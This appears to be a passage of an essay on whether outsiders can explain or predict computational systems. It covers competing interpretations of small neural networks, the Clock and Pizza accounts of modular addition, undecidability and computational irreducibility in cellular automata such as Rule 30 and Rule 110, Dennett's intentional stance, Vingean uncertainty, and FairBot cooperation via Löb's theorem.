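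### Forty-five thousand readings of one network

Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee that only one algorithm will fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR and searched it almost exhaustively for explanations. They could try every part of the network because it had only two hidden layers of three units each.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the ways of reading its units as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. There were 535.8 on average, or 45,543 interpretations in all.

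A single unit can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose a unit adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count 1 or 2 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2. Each choice changes what the next layer seems to be doing, so the possible interpretations of the network multiply.

The team also worked in the other direction, first writing down two different algorithms for XOR and then searching the network for places where the swaps agreed every time. They found perfect mappings for both algorithms, 159 in total.

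Larger networks had more competing interpretations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number found through circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to four gates. In a much larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

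Some of this variety is less troubling than it seems from the numbers, because a network can have two redundant routes to the answer. Each will work when the other has been cut out, and an engineer would say that the network has a backup. Testing a circuit in isolation can't show what the rest of the network was contributing. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, which would require a reason for everything an explanation leaves out. But they don't expect simplicity to determine which explanation is right, because choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments.

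They also consider whether an interpretation needs to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Someone who wants only to predict a network's output could likewise use any of the 45,543 interpretations, since all of them give the right answer for XOR. But the interpretations can disagree about what would happen if someone edited or retrained the network, so an outsider who cares about those cases can't choose one at random.

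### Comparing two networks without interpreting either

It might be easier to tell whether two networks carry out the same algorithm than to say which algorithm either one carries out. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. They test for equivalence without writing down either interpretation.

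Their method makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the behaviour in question, so the variants should still carry out the same algorithm. It then compares the networks' internal activations, treating two networks as similar if a linear map can turn one's activations into the other's. If the two networks share an algorithm, each should be about as close to the other as to its own variant. The score is 1 if a network's own variant is closer about half the time, and 0 if it is always closer.

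Sun and Toneva first tested their method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sorted the list, and two counted. They then built 100 transformers for each algorithm, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while a sorting network paired with a counting network scored 0.01. The method therefore detected similarities between the sorting algorithms as well as differences.

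They then used sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi to compare Pythia models with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Earlier researchers had concluded that the two families solve the task differently. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. A Pythia model with 160 million weights also appeared to use the same algorithm as one with 2.8 billion. If so, someone could save much compute by studying the small model and applying the explanation to the large one.

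This shortcut still depends on earlier work, because the researchers relied on published studies that had found the relevant circuits to know which components they could safely alter. The comparison also assumes that linear similarity is the right kind, which is the assumption Sutter and colleagues couldn't justify. Two Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against two of the GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

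### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers have argued longest about this question in the case of modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) described two algorithms in networks trained on the same sums. Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle.

Suppose a network has to add 9 and 5 on a twelve-hour clock. If it uses the Clock algorithm, it adds their angles. Nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five o'clock is at 150, so the sum is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock. Computing the coordinates of the point at two o'clock requires multiplying coordinates of the points at nine and five o'clock.

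In the Pizza algorithm, the network adds the two points as arrows from the centre. The combined arrow points midway between them, to seven o'clock, and doubling 7 gives 14, which is again two o'clock. This takes only addition, but the combined arrow gets shorter as the numbers move apart. For 9 and 3, which are opposite each other, the arrows cancel and give no information about the answer. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles at once, with the numbers spaced differently on each, so a pair opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

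The 2023 work assigned the Clock algorithm to transformers with ordinary attention, which combines information from different positions in the input, and the Pizza algorithm to transformers whose attention was held constant. If such similar networks could learn unrelated algorithms for such a simple task, there would be little hope of finding common patterns in large models.

Both algorithms produce correct answers, so we can't use correct answers to tell which one a network carries out. But the two algorithms imply different shapes for the activations. If we plot the combined points for all pairs of numbers, the Clock gives a circle, because every point is the same distance from the centre, while the Pizza gives a filled disc. The algorithms also differ in whether the network's response should depend on how far apart the two numbers are.

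Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, checked both predictions on the original trained models, which added numbers on a clock with 59 hours. They grouped the units that used the same circle and studied each group as a whole rather than unit by unit. In the supposed Clock network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in these units, and the points formed a disc, as in the Pizza network. Both networks also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which had been regarded as the mark of a Pizza network.

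The team also offered a reason. Each unit in the first layer after attention adds a wave that depends on the first number to a wave that depends on the second. If the two waves are always in step, the activations must form a disc; otherwise, they form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case produces the Clock's circle. The torus did appear, but in a simpler kind of network that receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together.

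So the evidence is now against the Clock as a description of what these networks learn by themselves. But that evidence comes from the shape of activations in one layer, which doesn't show how later layers use them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* found an abstract algorithm behind both supposed Clocks and supposed Pizzas that also covers the later steps. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of units favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, about four apart in one case, and the groups together favour only the correct one.

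Researchers agree that these networks arrange the numbers in a circle, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found this. Whether the Clock or the Pizza description is right still matters for predicting a network's mistakes. The Clock description implies that each circle is equally informative about every pair of numbers, while the Pizza description identifies the pairs for which a circle is nearly useless.

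### Must the algorithm be short?

All these descriptions are much shorter than the networks they describe, which Seiller argues is essential. A list of a network's weight matrices, with instructions to apply them in order, is formally an algorithm that the network carries out, but we learn nothing new from it. He therefore proposes that a network is explainable in a strong sense only if it carries out an algorithm much shorter than itself.

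To make this exact, he chooses a function f that grows more slowly than n, so that f(n)/n approaches zero as n increases. A program of size n has a succinct algorithm if it carries out some algorithm of size f(n) or less. If f is the square root, for example, a program of a million bits must carry out an algorithm of at most a thousand bits to meet this definition.

Seiller shows that most large programs fail this test. There are 2^1,000,000 programs of a million bits but fewer than 2^1,001 descriptions of up to a thousand bits, so most of these programs have no description that short. This doesn't tell us much about trained networks, since training doesn't pick weights at random. The argument also needs a fixed procedure for turning each algorithm into a program. Otherwise one algorithm could stand for any number of programs, and a single step labelled "compute the answer" would be a succinct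 algorithm for all of them. Unrestricted steps make this criterion trivial, just as unrestricted maps make causal abstraction trivial.

A network that has only memorised its training data is a good test of the proposal. Suppose someone gives each of the 3,481 pairs of numbers on the 59-hour clock a random answer and trains a network until it knows them all. There is no rule to find, and at about 5.9 bits per answer, the whole table takes about 20,500 bits to record. According to *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026), a complete and faithful explanation of a system that reproduces its target exactly can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that target. For a random table, that program is almost certainly about as long as the table, so a cleverer explanation wouldn't help.

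Whether this network has a succinct algorithm depends on its size and which f we choose. If it has 100,000 weights of 32 bits each, its size is 3.2 million bits. If f is the square root, the limit is about 1,800 bits, so the table is too long. If f is n^0.9, the limit is about 700,000 bits, and "look up the answer in this table" easily qualifies, provided that the network works like a lookup. Seiller leaves the choice of f open. A generous choice would favour wastefully large networks, because adding spare weights makes the same table look more succinct. Surprise accounting avoids this by counting an explanation's length against it and comparing the explanation with the behaviour it accounts for.

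Suppose the network has memorised the correct sums instead. The function it computes has a very short description, but the network doesn't carry out that description. If it was trained on every pair, its outputs will match those of a network that adds, so we would have to look inside it, for instance by swapping activations. If it was trained on only half of them, we can test it on the rest, as Geiger and colleagues recommend, because only a network that adds will get those right. They cite evidence that some networks gradually replace memorised answers with a general method during training.

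With a strict choice of f, then, the criterion classes the network with random answers as unexplainable. That seems right if we want to know why 17 and 40 give 3, since the only reason is that the training data paired them with 3. But anyone with the training data can easily predict this network's answers without running it. The data is a table of the answers, and looking one up takes a few operations, while a forward pass may take 200,000. Conversely, a program of a few lines may take billions of steps to finish, and knowing its algorithm perfectly doesn't always provide a faster way to get its output.

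## Are there programs whose output can be learned only by running them?

The Collatz program is only a few lines long, but nobody knows how to predict it. It starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, that takes 111 steps. Nobody has proved that every starting number reaches 1 or found a formula for the number of steps.

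Computer scientists have proved two limits on computation, but neither explains such failures, because neither shows that a particular program has no shortcut. The first is that no single method can answer every question about what programs eventually do. The second is that some problems take at least a certain amount of time, whatever method is used. The physicist Stephen Wolfram believes that many programs have no shortcut. He calls them computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find their later states faster than by stepping through them. This is still a conjecture, even for his favourite example.

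### No method works for every program

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had written a checker that could. We could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text. The contrary program loops forever if the checker predicts that the program would stop, and stops otherwise. When we give the contrary program its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong about at least one program.

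Henry Gordon Rice later extended this result to almost every question about a program's behaviour. For example, suppose a method could recognise every program that doubles its input. For any program, we could write a second one that runs the first, discards the result and then doubles its own input. The second program doubles its input only if the first stops, so the method would also solve the halting problem. Similar constructions work for any property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

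Both proofs concern methods that must work for every program. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, points out that the proofs still allow many separate methods, each correct for a broad class of programs. A result about a family of programs also doesn't automatically apply to each member. John Conway showed in 1972 that no method can settle such questions for all rules similar to the Collatz rule. But as *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) notes, this doesn't show that the question about the Collatz rule itself is undecidable.

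Undecidability can still affect a single program in one way. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, mention that for every formal system of proof, some program runs forever but the system can't prove that it does. An outsider would need stronger axioms to prove that the program runs forever.

Questions with a time limit are always decidable, because we can run the program until the limit. This applies to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, even though it can carry out any computation. Generation 10,000 always arrives after a fixed number of steps, and sometimes we can skip them. For instance, a two-by-two block of live cells on an empty grid never changes. *Conways game of life as an analogue to a habitable world* (2024) is therefore wrong to conclude from the undecidability of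 the halting problem that the only way to find generation 10,000 is to work through all the generations before it.

Questions about a neural network's outputs on prompts of limited length are decidable too, although brute force would usually cost far too much.

### Some problems need a minimum amount of time

The contrary program also works with a time limit, and this gives the time hierarchy theorem. The time-limited version takes the text of any program, n symbols long, and runs that program on the same text for up to n² steps. If that program answers yes or no within the limit, the contrary program gives the opposite answer. No program that always finishes within n² steps can match the contrary program on every input, because the two give different answers when the input is the faster program's own text.

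Running another program while counting its steps takes some extra steps, so the contrary program needs somewhat more than n² steps. According to Zwirn and Delahaye, a computer can evaluate some functions in about n² log² n steps but not in about n². For an input of a million symbols, the first number is about 400 times the second.

Nobody can therefore build an interpreter, a program that runs any other program, that is much faster than the best existing ones. Such an interpreter could be used to compute some functions faster than the theorem allows. This is a proved limit on all-purpose methods for predicting programs, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut for a particular program. For example, the formula gives the same result as the loop that adds up a million numbers, without doing a million additions.

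The theorem also doesn't set a minimum time for a single input because, as Zwirn and Delahaye observe, the fastest program for one fixed output just prints it. That program exists, though it doesn't help someone who doesn't know the output. Formal results about speed therefore have to concern a single program that gives the right answer for infinitely many inputs.

### Rule 30 and its relatives

Wolfram's main examples are elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. The colours of three neighbouring cells in one row determine the colour of the cell below the middle one. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so a rule is a list of eight results. If we write black as 1 and white as 0, the list is a binary number, and the rule is named after that number.

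| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 150 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose we start with one black cell and want to know the colour of a cell on row 1,000,000, counting the starting row as row 1. Running the rule means filling in up to a trillion cells. For Rule 150, Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) gives a shortcut for the column next to the centre. The cell is black if the row number, written in binary, ends in an odd number of zeros, and white otherwise. A million is 11110100001001000000 in binary, which ends in six zeros, so the cell is white.

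Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Rule 30. According to MathWorld, its centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Wolfram has looked for regularities in the column with statistical tests and neural networks and found none. Yet Rule 30 differs from Rule 150 by only one term. If we call the three cells p, q and r, Rule 150 gives the remainder when p + q + r is divided by 2, and Rule 30 gives the remainder for p + q + r + qr. Wolfram attributes all of Rule 30's complexity to the qr term.

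Some parts of the Rule 30 pattern are easier to compute than others. Cells near the right-hand edge depend only on earlier cells that were at least as close to the edge. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023) used the 121 diagonals closest to the edge to reach row 2^40, or about row 1.1 trillion. That requires about 130 trillion cells, whereas the full pattern to that depth has more than 10^24.

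In October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the centre column. He asked whether it ever becomes periodic, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes at least on the order of n operations. Running the rule takes about n² operations, so even a yes to the third question could leave room for a shortcut that, for the millionth cell, cuts a trillion operations to a million. Elementary CA Zoo's *Rule 30 · randomness · pseudorandom number generation*, an undated web page, lists all three questions as unresolved. Wolfram suspects there is no shortcut, but he warns that such things are very hard to prove. Almost all the minimum running times that anyone has proved are little more than the time needed to read the input.

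### A formal definition of irreducibility

Zwirn and Delahaye set out to make Wolfram's idea exact. They couldn't simply say that the only way to reach the nth state is through all the earlier ones. Someone could write a program that computes a slightly altered version of every row and corrects only the last. It would avoid all the original rows, but nobody would call it a shortcut. Their definition therefore allows for near copies:

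1. Take the fastest program that lists the states in order, and let T(n) be the time it takes to reach state n. It spends T(n)/n on each state, on average.
2. Another program approximates this one if, on its way to state n, it writes down some data for each earlier state in order. A fixed procedure must be able to turn the data for any state into the state itself in much less time than that average.
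3. The process is irreducible if every program that can find state n, for all n, approximates the fastest listing program.

They then prove that stepping through an irreducible process is the fastest way to find its nth state, apart from a constant factor. Any program that finds the nth state approximates the listing program, so we can pause it at each piece of data, work out the corresponding state and write it down. The result is a program that lists all the states, and the pauses add negligible time. This new program can't be faster than the fastest program that lists the states, so the original program can't be either.

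*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) defines a system as irreducible if predicting it takes at least about as long as simulating it. It then presents the absence of shortcuts as a theorem, although the definition already assumes it.

But Zwirn and Delahaye left open whether any particular process meets their definition. Their candidates include Rule 30, Rule 110 and writing out 2^n in decimal. The last looks doubtful. Listing the powers of two one by one takes about n² steps, because the numbers keep getting longer. Repeated squaring with a fast multiplication method skips most of the powers and reaches 2^n in little more than n steps. If that is right, their own theorem rules this candidate out. A later paper, *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), cites evidence that irreducibility can depend on how one represents a problem. The powers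 of two illustrate this too, since in binary 2^n is just a 1 followed by n zeros.

### What is proved about Rule 110

More is known about Rule 110 than about Rule 30. Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation. Some questions about its long-run behaviour are therefore undecidable. One example, from *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024), is whether a certain moving pattern, called a glider, will ever appear from a given starting segment.

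The universality of Rule 110 doesn't rule out shortcuts, although *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) infers from it that one must simulate every step. An all-white row stays white forever, so we can predict the millionth row immediately. Wolfram stresses that universality means only that suitable starting rows exist. We can't infer from it how a particular row will behave or how long a particular result takes to compute.

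A more relevant theorem is that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, which Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved, according to *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009). The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that is at most some fixed power of the input's size. Predicting t steps of Rule 110 from a given row is in P, because simulating them takes about t² updates.

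Some problems in P can be solved much faster when many processors share the work. The class NC contains those for which the time then grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* describes such a speedup as the kind of shortcut one would want for a cellular automaton. If the time grew as the square of the logarithm, for example, a million steps might take only about 400 rounds of parallel work.

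A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. If Rule 110 had a parallel shortcut of this kind, so would every problem in P. *Nontrivial Turmites are Turing-universal* (2017) notes that NC and P are believed to be different, but nobody has proved it. The translation into Rule 110 has been proved, but the claim that Rule 110 has no parallel shortcut depends on this unproved assumption.

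Even if that assumption is true, a single processor might be able to skip most of the steps. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* describes deliberately slow P-complete automata. Some take about n² steps to simulate n steps of a Turing machine, the simple model computer that Turing used in his proof. Anyone who recognised the Turing machine inside such an automaton could run that machine for a thousand steps instead of running the automaton for a million. P-completeness also concerns predictions from arbitrary starting rows, so it doesn't show how hard it is to predict the pattern that grows from one black cell.

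### Weak emergence

Philosophers have used irreducibility to explain why some large-scale patterns surprise people who know everything about the parts. As Tabatabaei Ghomi recounts, Mark Bedau holds that a feature of a system is weakly emergent if we can derive it from the small-scale interactions only by simulating them. We can use a formula to calculate where an ideal pendulum will be at any time, but we have to follow a pinball from one bumper to the next to find out where it will be.

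But perhaps there is a formula for the ball's path, and the pinball player just hasn't found it. Before trigonometry, people may have thought there was no formula for pendulums either. Bedau appeals to irreducibility to rule out an undiscovered formula. If the ball's path is irreducible, no one will ever find a shortcut.

Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that irreducibility rules out only perfect prediction, meaning prediction that covers every case, extends indefinitely far into the future or is completely precise. Even the best scientific predictions don't meet those standards. If weak emergence means only that nobody can predict a system perfectly without running it, then every physical system is weakly emergent. But if we accept imperfect predictions, an irreducible system may still be predictable.

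Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates the point about time with programs that count bacteria dividing once per generation. A program that adds one for every bacterium makes more than a billion additions to reach generation 30, while a program that doubles the total makes 30 doublings. But a doubling program padded with extra operations is slower than the adding program until generation 10. Definitions like Zwirn and Delahaye's compare how running times grow in the long run, so they don't rule out a faster answer within the time someone cares about.

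This last argument helps an outsider only a little, because being a few times faster on short runs is no use to someone who can carry out only a millionth of a long one. The argument about precision is stronger, but it shows only that a good approximation may exist. It also doesn't apply to everything we might want to know. A cell in Rule 30's centre column is either black or white, so a prediction of its colour can't be nearly right. A forecaster could give odds for each colour, but fifty-fifty odds wouldn't help predict it.

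### Predicting blocks of cells

The best evidence for the argument about precision comes from Israeli and Goldenfeld's *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and gave each block a single colour, which discarded some of the detail. They then looked for a rule that would predict the blocks' later colours from their earlier ones. Running the original automaton and then grouping the cells had to give exactly the same result as grouping the cells first and then running the new rule.

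Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and coloured a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow Rule 128, under which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so black regions shrink from both ends.

We can see why from the original rule. Under Rule 146, a cell becomes black only if the three cells above it are all black, or if just the left or just the right one is black. Trying these cases side by side shows that three neighbouring black cells can come only from five neighbouring black cells on the row above. We therefore know that a stretch of 300 black cells with white cells on both sides loses one cell at each end on every row and disappears after 150 steps, whatever the random-looking pattern around it.

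Israeli and Goldenfeld found such simplified descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The other 16 were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. They suspected that they had failed on these only because they lacked computing power. There are 65,534 ways to assign two colours to blocks of four cells, excluding the two that give every block the same colour, and more than four billion for blocks of five.

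The figure of 240 overstates how predictable these rules are. If the new rule is as complicated as the old one, we still have to run it. One description of Rule 110 used blocks of six cells and removed only one of the 64 possible blocks. Such a description saves at most a constant factor in computation. Large savings come only when the new rule is easy to predict, as Rule 128 is.

Another description reduces Rule 110 to Rule 0, which turns every cell white after one step. It divides each row into blocks of five cells and colours a block black if its cells are white, black, white, black, white, and white otherwise. Under Rule 110, that sequence can never appear after the starting row, so every later block is white. We can prove this by checking the 128 groups of seven cells that could lie above the sequence. The result holds for every later row from every possible start, although Israeli and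 Goldenfeld call the example trivial.

Their less trivial example is a 14-colour universal automaton devised by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled some gaps in its rule in a convenient way, then reduced it to a four-colour automaton in which nothing ever changes. The reduced version represents three kinds of lasting structure in the original and leaves out everything else. So we can sometimes predict part of a system's behaviour exactly even when its full behaviour is undecidable.

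### One hash and a million hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of bits that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, and changing a single letter in the file typically changes about half of them. Nobody knows a way to find the last bit of a particular file's hash that is much faster than computing the hash. Someone without enough computing time to do that can only guess, and will be right half the time.

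But we can predict that about half of a million different files will have a hash that ends in the bit 0, without computing any of the hashes. If the last bits behave like coin tosses, the share will usually be within a tenth of a percentage point of 50 per cent. About one hash in 1,048,576 should end in twenty zero bits, so a sample of a thousand hashes would almost certainly contain none, and we would have to try about a million files to find one.

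These estimates aren't proofs. We assume that 0 and 1 are equally common because nobody has found a reason for an imbalance, but a designer could have hidden one. For Rule 30 we can prove the corresponding result. Changing the left-hand cell of any three always changes the colour of the cell below the middle one. The colour of a cell a million steps below the starting row can depend on 2,000,001 starting cells. If we change only the leftmost of these, the leftmost relevant cell on every later row also changes, down to the cell itself. We can therefore pair the possible starting rows so that the two in each pair differ only in that leftmost cell. Exactly one row in each pair makes the final cell black, so exactly half of all starting rows do.

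Finding that average required no runs, even though nobody knows a shortcut for finding the colour that a particular starting row produces. We can't infer from the average how often each colour appears in the column below a single black cell, which is the subject of Wolfram's prize question. In the first billion cells of that column, he counted 500,025,038 black and 499,974,962 white. The totals are close, but they don't prove that the shares become equal in the long run.

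Irreducibility matters most to an outsider who wants one exact output of a long computation. It doesn't directly apply to a single forward pass, because the formal definition compares running times as the number of steps grows, and a forward pass has a fixed number of steps. A forward pass is hard to predict because it uses so many weights.

Irreducibility doesn't rule out proofs about a program's behaviour either. In 1986 Erica Jen proved that no two columns of the pattern that Rule 30 grows from one black cell can both become periodic. If we know two neighbouring columns, we can work out the column to their left, because only one colour for each left-hand cell is consistent with the cells we know. If both columns eventually repeated, every column to their left would start repeating at the same row and with the same period. But the black edge of the pattern moves only one cell to the left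 per step, so a column far enough away stays white for longer than a period after that row and then turns black, which a repeating column can't do. The proof covers infinitely many rows, which running Rule 30 for a billion steps could not do.

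## Can an agent's choice be foreseen from its goal or its source code?

If a friend promises to bring wine to dinner, we expect them to bring it, though nobody could predict this by tracing the signals in the friend's brain. We treat the friend as an agent, something that chooses its actions to reach its goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of belief on this habit. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a system will do.

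From the physical stance, we predict a system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. This always works in principle, but it usually takes far too much calculation. From the design stance, we assume that the system will do what it was built to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but we would need the physical stance to predict what the clock would do if filled with liquid helium. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants.

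The intentional stance rarely predicts a single action. A chess position may allow forty legal moves, of which perhaps six have any merit. Someone who assumes the player wants to win can therefore guess the next move about one time in six instead of one time in forty. Similarly, Dennett thought we can't predict a stock trader's exact purchases, but can sometimes be confident that the trader won't buy shares in utilities today.

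### Martians on Wall Street

Robert Nozick objected that a sufficiently clever observer could predict what we do without attributing beliefs to us. He imagined Martians who could follow every particle on Wall Street and calculate the closing value of the Dow Jones index days ahead. We would be as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. So perhaps we count as having beliefs only for observers who can't predict our behavior from physics.

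Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a real pattern, however accurate their predictions were. Suppose they predict every movement of a broker's fingers and vocal cords as the broker phones in an order for 500 shares in General Motors. They wouldn't see that the broker could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. They would be like someone who has the full trace of a sorting program but can't say what it would do with another list. If they simulated the alternative phone calls too, they'd have more cases but still wouldn't know what the cases have in common.

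He also imagined a contest between a Martian and a human. Both overhear a woman telling someone on the telephone to pick up wine on the way home with the boss. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among many other things, how the car will brake at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision.

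### Is it only a useful fiction?

The main objection to Dennett's view is that a description can help us predict something without being true of it. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning wants the best path to the ground and sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. Thinking this way helped protect a water pump, but lightning doesn't want anything. Saying that a chess program, or even a person, wants something might be the same sort of convenient fiction.

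Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used compression to test whether a pattern is real. Listing every dot in a picture of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits. If the rows alternate ten black dots with ten white ones, except for nine dots of the wrong colour, we can instead give the rule and the positions of the nine exceptions, at about ten bits each, which is much shorter. On his account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. A real pattern is there whether or not observers choose to look for it. People can get rich by betting on real patterns, but the only way to make money from astrology is to sell it to others.

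He applied the test to the Game of Life, in which someone could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of about ten trillion cells. Predicting its next move from the rule for single cells would mean updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of generations. An observer who realised that the pattern was playing chess could often guess the move without written calculation. The guess might be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray debris might break the machine.

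This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the patterns exist only in our heads. It is weaker as a defence of beliefs and desires, because many things that nobody would call agents also compress well. Dennett excluded some of them by asking what the intentional stance adds. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is adds nothing, because we already knew that it wouldn't move. The test also doesn't show that anything inside a system corresponds to each belief we attribute to it. Dennett treated that correspondence as a separate claim about brains, plausible but unproven. A successful prediction from goals therefore gives an outsider evidence about a system's behaviour, but not yet about its mechanism.

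### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its choices when the agent is much cleverer than the person predicting them. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this point from a remark by the novelist Vernor Vinge, and *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the remark. Vinge wanted to write about a human with artificially amplified intelligence, but his editor, John Campbell, told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. An author can't work out what a character much cleverer than the author would do.

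In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict its move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. So weaker players, including its programmers, can't predict all its moves, but they can be confident that it will beat them.

They predict that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Deep Blue has won, but not which one, how many moves the game will take or what the next move will be.

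*Vingean uncertainty* argues that this confidence about the result is not already contained in your guesses about the moves. Suppose you give a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make in a position, and someone builds a program, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Before every move, you give the same probabilities to RandomBlue's possible moves as to Deep Blue's, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought very unlikely, you suspect that it found something you missed, whereas you assume that the same move by RandomBlue is a blunder.

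With unlimited computing power, you could follow every line of play to its end, and your beliefs about the moves would have to agree with your beliefs about the result. In practice you can't, so to predict the result you need to know separately that Deep Blue chooses moves for their chance of winning and does this better than you.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the argument to domains too complicated for perfect play, and to people predicting without a machine. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no opponent can be too clever to predict in that game. A reader of that page objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict its moves exactly. That is true, but the person would be running the program by hand. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so a person who checked one position a second would need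 more than six years to repeat one second of its search.

Knowing the goal is also not enough when the opponents are well matched. Two chess networks both have the goal of winning, so predicting the win rate between them takes some knowledge of how well each one plays.

### Two programs that read each other's code

In some cases nobody can predict a program's choice by running it, because the run never ends. The standard example is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets more than 2 and the cooperator gets less than 1. So each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

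Suppose the players are programs, and each can read the other's source code before choosing. A program might simulate its opponent to see what it will do. If the opponent does the same, the first program simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on forever.

A simple program avoids this by cooperating only with exact copies of itself, so nobody can exploit it. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this method is fragile. If someone adds a comment to one copy, the two programs defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how they work.

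*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. If the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

It's less obvious what two FairBots will do. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. We know that if there is a proof that both cooperate, each will find its half and cooperate. But that if-then statement would also be true if no such proof existed and both defected.

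Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, settles the matter. It states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Here S is the statement that both programs cooperate. To see why the theorem holds in this case, let K be the sentence "if K is provable, then both programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for writing sentences that refer to themselves in this way. The argument then goes as follows:

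1. Suppose K is provable. Then the system can also prove that K is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical task.
2. Together, K and the fact that K is provable give a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. If there is such a proof, the programs find it and cooperate.
4. So if K is provable, both programs cooperate. This is what K states, so we have now proved K.
5. K is therefore provable, and it follows that both programs cooperate.

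The formal system can carry out all of these steps, so the FairBots can find the proof. They needn't share any code, or even use the same formal system, as long as both systems can prove a common core of statements.

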